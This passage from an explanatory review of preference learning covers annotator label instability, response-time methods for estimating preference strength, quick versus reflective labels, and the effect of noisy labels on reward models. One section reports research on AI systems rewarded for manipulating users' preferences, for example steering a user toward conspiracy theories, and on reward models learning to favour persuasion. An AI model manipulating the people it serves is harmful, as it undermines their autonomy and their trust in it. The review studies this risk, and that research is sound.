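Answers were less stable when the pair was difficult and when people responded slowly. Keswani and colleagues take this as a sign that the changes are more than random noise, but fixed values with random errors would produce the same pattern. The models they fitted to each person's choices in each session provide better evidence. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed (correlation −0.12). The effect is small, but independent errors around fixed values should not produce it.

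When the researchers trained a neural network on each person's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because no model can predict random choices. But for the least stable group, errors also became more common as people made more choices after the training data ended. This increase was statistically significant for three of the four training sessions and narrowly missed significance for the fourth.

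Many of the more stable participants relied on fewer features over time. They may have been tired, in which case a developer should trust their early labels, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later ones are better. If someone answers A, A and then B, averaging out noise favours A, while a method that gives most weight to recent labels may favour B. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers can't tell from choices alone which approach is right and also need people's reasons.

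### Estimating strength from response time

A single label gives the direction of a preference but not its strength. Response time might supply the strength, if people decide as the drift-diffusion model describes. Rearranging that model's formula for the mean decision time T gives

v/a = (2P − 1)/T,

where v is now the gap in reward between the two answers, a is the bound, and P is the chance of choosing the better answer. With a bound of 1 and noise of 1, the model gives these values:

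| Reward gap | Chooses the better answer | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 1.00 s |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 s |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 s |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 s |

A developer would need many labels to tell a gap of 2 from a gap of 4 by choices alone, but decisions take half as long at the larger gap. Decision times for the two small gaps are almost identical. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) likewise found that response times help with strong preferences but add little for weak ones.

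Most datasets contain only one or a few labels for each pair, so developers can't calculate P and T pair by pair. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, fit one reward model to all the pairs together. Let Y be 1 if the annotator picks A and −1 if she picks B. With the bound at 1, the reward gap r equals the average Y divided by the average T. The obvious method is to estimate the mean time t for each pair and then choose r to minimise (Y − r × t)², but any error in t then passes straight into r. Sawarni and colleagues instead minimise the average of

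(Y − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)²,

where r₀ is a rough first estimate of the gap, based on the choices alone. If r₀ and r both equal the true gap, t cancels out. What remains inside the brackets is Y − r × T, which averages zero. A moderate error in t therefore does little harm.

They prove that, for simple linear rewards, the variance of the usual choice-only estimate grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the variance of their estimate grows much more slowly. Their method also made smaller errors in a test on a dataset of about 500,000 generated images. But they simulated the choices and response times with the drift-diffusion model itself, so the test shows how well the method works if people decide that way.

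*ResponseRank* makes a weaker assumption, that an annotator's faster choices reflect stronger preferences than her slower ones. It ranks each annotator's comparisons by speed and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger reward gaps. With simulated response times, this matched ordinary training while using 61–83% of the data.

The gain disappeared when real response times were used to measure preference strength. The researchers trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers, and tested the models on a separate benchmark. Using annotators' own statements of whether a preference was slight or clear improved the score by 0.6 percentage points, which was not significant (p = 0.41). Ranking pairs by how much four annotators agreed improved it by 3.0 points.

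The recorded times may have failed because they included time spent filling in other ratings and writing justifications. Times from a dataset with a simpler task might work better. Agreement did work, which is useful to developers, but it measures how widely people share a preference rather than how strongly each person holds it. For example, four people can agree on an answer that each of them only slightly prefers.

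### What a slow answer means

In the metacognitive control model, a person thinks for longer when the options are close, when she is unsure what either is worth, or when the decision matters more. Lee and Daunizeau tested all three with food:

| Reason for a slow answer | Evidence from food choices | Application to AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| The options are close | Response time fell as the gap grew | Assumed by response-time methods; no gain with MultiPref |
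| The person is uncertain | Response time fell with certainty, though some later experiments found no clear effect | Extrapolation |
| The decision matters | People took longer when they would have to eat the food | Extrapolation |

Only the first reason justifies treating a slow answer as a weak preference. An annotator might take great care over a question about chest pain and little over a request for a joke. Suppose the reward gap is 2 in both cases, but she sets the bound at 2 for the medical question and 1 for the joke. Her mean decision time is then 1.00 seconds for the medical question and 0.48 for the joke, and a method that assumes a constant bound halves the strength of her medical preference. Comparing her response times only with each other, as *ResponseRank* does, doesn't solve this, because her bound changes from question to question.

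Stated confidence is ambiguous in a similar way. In the metacognitive model, confidence stays the same if the gap between the two estimates doubles and both variances quadruple. "Slightly better" could therefore mean a small difference between two answers the annotator understands well, or a larger difference between two she can hardly judge. An expert or more time would help mainly in the second case.

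*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained and tested its model only on pairs where people had called one answer much better, because people repeated those labels more often. This gives cleaner data but may exclude pairs whose answers differed greatly but were hard to assess. Developers could ask annotators how sure they are about each answer separately, though such certainty ratings were unreliable in the experiments with food.

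Response time might still help when annotators disagree. Suppose the 71 people who picked A value it 1 point more than B, while the 29 who picked B value it 4 points more than A. A's average advantage over B is 0.71 × 1 − 0.29 × 4 = −0.45 points, so B has the higher average value although most people prefer A. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that one choice and one response time from each of many anonymous people are enough to recover this average if everyone uses the same bound. Their method worked on simulated data and on choices between sooner and later payments, where an estimate from choices alone stayed biased however much data it used.

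The shared bound is a strong assumption. If careful people need more evidence before they choose, the method treats their caution as indifference and gives their preferences too little weight. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also holds the bound fixed when it shows that response times let a reward model adapt to new annotators when labels alone can't.

### Quick or considered labels

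If people revise their values while comparing answers, a developer has to decide how long they should think before labeling. The argument for giving them more time is that a first impression misses whatever takes effort to notice, such as a mistake in the third paragraph. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that people form their preferences in unfamiliar situations by reflecting. In its method, an AI system guides people through a dialogue about their values before learning from them.

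Quick labels are cheaper, so a developer can collect more of them. Suppose a quick label matches what a person would conclude after long thought 65% of the time, and a slower one does so 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority vote of seven quick labels also matches that conclusion 80% of the time. But if people consistently favour confident, polished answers at first, collecting more quick labels won't correct the bias.

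Quick labels may also be closer to how users react to an answer they read once, without another beside it. Lee and Holyoak found that much of the spreading in snack ratings during a choice had disappeared by the final rating. Their finding is about snacks, but if it extends to chatbot answers, a long comparison may exaggerate differences that soon stop mattering to the annotator.

In a marketplace setting, *RLHS* (2025) compared models trained on immediate feedback with models trained on feedback that took later outcomes into account. People were slightly more satisfied at first with the model trained on immediate feedback (3.74). Their satisfaction with it fell sharply once they learned the outcomes (p = 4 × 10⁻⁹), and the other model then scored higher (3.71). This is good evidence against relying on immediate satisfaction, but because people had received new information, it doesn't show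 that thinking longer about the same information would have helped.

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues followed eight people's everyday chatbot use for two weeks. A browser extension prompted them for ratings after a conversation and again when it detected a related event, such as an email confirming a booking. Of 182 conversations, 71 had a second rating. Trust changed (p = 0.045), mostly downwards, and participants said this was because they had checked the advice or reconsidered their options.

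That result is tentative. The participants rated six qualities, so one p-value just below 0.05 could easily be chance. The second prompt also asked whether they would now rate the conversation differently, which may have encouraged them to change their ratings. A better experiment would randomly assign annotators to answer quickly or slowly from the same information, then check which labels better predict what they think a week later.

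### When the system can change the preference

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider AI systems that can change people's preferences as well as learn from them. In their model, a person's state of mind, θ, determines how much reward each action earns, and the system's actions can change θ. Evaluating each action therefore also requires a rule for choosing which θ to use.

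In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob rates being shown them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates them at +100. Suppose doing nothing earns zero and Bob's preferences at the time of each action determine its reward. Showing him conspiracy theories ten times then earns −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, so training rewards the system for changing him. They argue that recommender systems trained on clicks over time have this kind of objective.

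Using Bob's original preferences throughout would remove that reward. But if he already believed in conspiracies when the system first learned his preferences, the same rule would reward the system for keeping him that way. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes a similar point about society, that a system tied to people's past preferences fits those people less and less well as their values change.

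Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find that each can either reward influence people wouldn't want or make the system so cautious that it often does nothing. They also show that the right rule can't be determined from the mathematics, because the same numbers can describe situations where the influence seems desirable and situations where it doesn't.

One possible answer is to assume that preferences change only because people learn what they really want, so developers can aim for the preferences a person would have after learning more. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls this a partial solution, because some changes come from drift or a decision to live differently, and the later preference is then no better informed than the earlier one. The solution fits the version of the metacognitive model in which people learn about fixed hidden values, but it does not fit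 a passing craving.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose regulating how preferences change. Among other conditions, people should endorse the changes on reflection, and the system's influence should be limited to prevent manipulation. Endorsement is hard to rely on, because Bob would endorse the change after becoming a conspiracy theorist. Limits on influence don't depend on his approval, but someone still has to decide which kinds of influence count as manipulation.

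Kanwal and Tran cite choice-induced preference change as one reason to think preferences aren't fixed, but the evidence for it is much narrower than their proposal. The changes measured in snack experiments are small, and the evidence that they last for years is weak. Carroll and colleagues' argument applies to any way of changing what people want, so it doesn't depend on this effect.

The risk is greatest when a system learns from the same users over many conversations. When an annotator compares two finished answers, the system has no later preferences of hers to influence. But a persuasive answer could still win by changing what she values as she reads it, and the reward model would then learn to favour persuasion. This is also an extrapolation, because the snack experiments did not involve persuasion.

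### Whether noisy labels are good enough

A developer might reply that this matters little for ordinary tasks, because most people can tell a correct answer from a wrong one, random errors average out, and training can give less weight to labels from less reliable annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves accept training on weak preferences, and Wu's reward models lost little accuracy when a tenth of the labels were wrong.

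This reply is strong when it matters only which answer is better, but weaker when the size of the difference also matters, because random errors shrink large gaps more than small ones. If 10% of labels are wrong, the Bradley–Terry rule turns a true gap of 4 into about 2.0, but a gap of 0.5 only into 0.4. Suppose a risky action is usually better than a safe one by 0.5, but one time in eight it is worse by 4. Its true average advantage is 0.875 × 0.5 − 0.125 × 4 = −0.06, so the safe action is better. With the shrunken gaps, the average advantage becomes +0.09, so the system chooses the risky action. Adding a term for mistakes, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, corrects this if developers know the error rate.

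Noisy labels can also give irrelevant features, such as an answer's length, more influence on a reward model's scores. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between length and score was 0.16 when the model trained on the original labels and 0.39 when half the labels were swapped.
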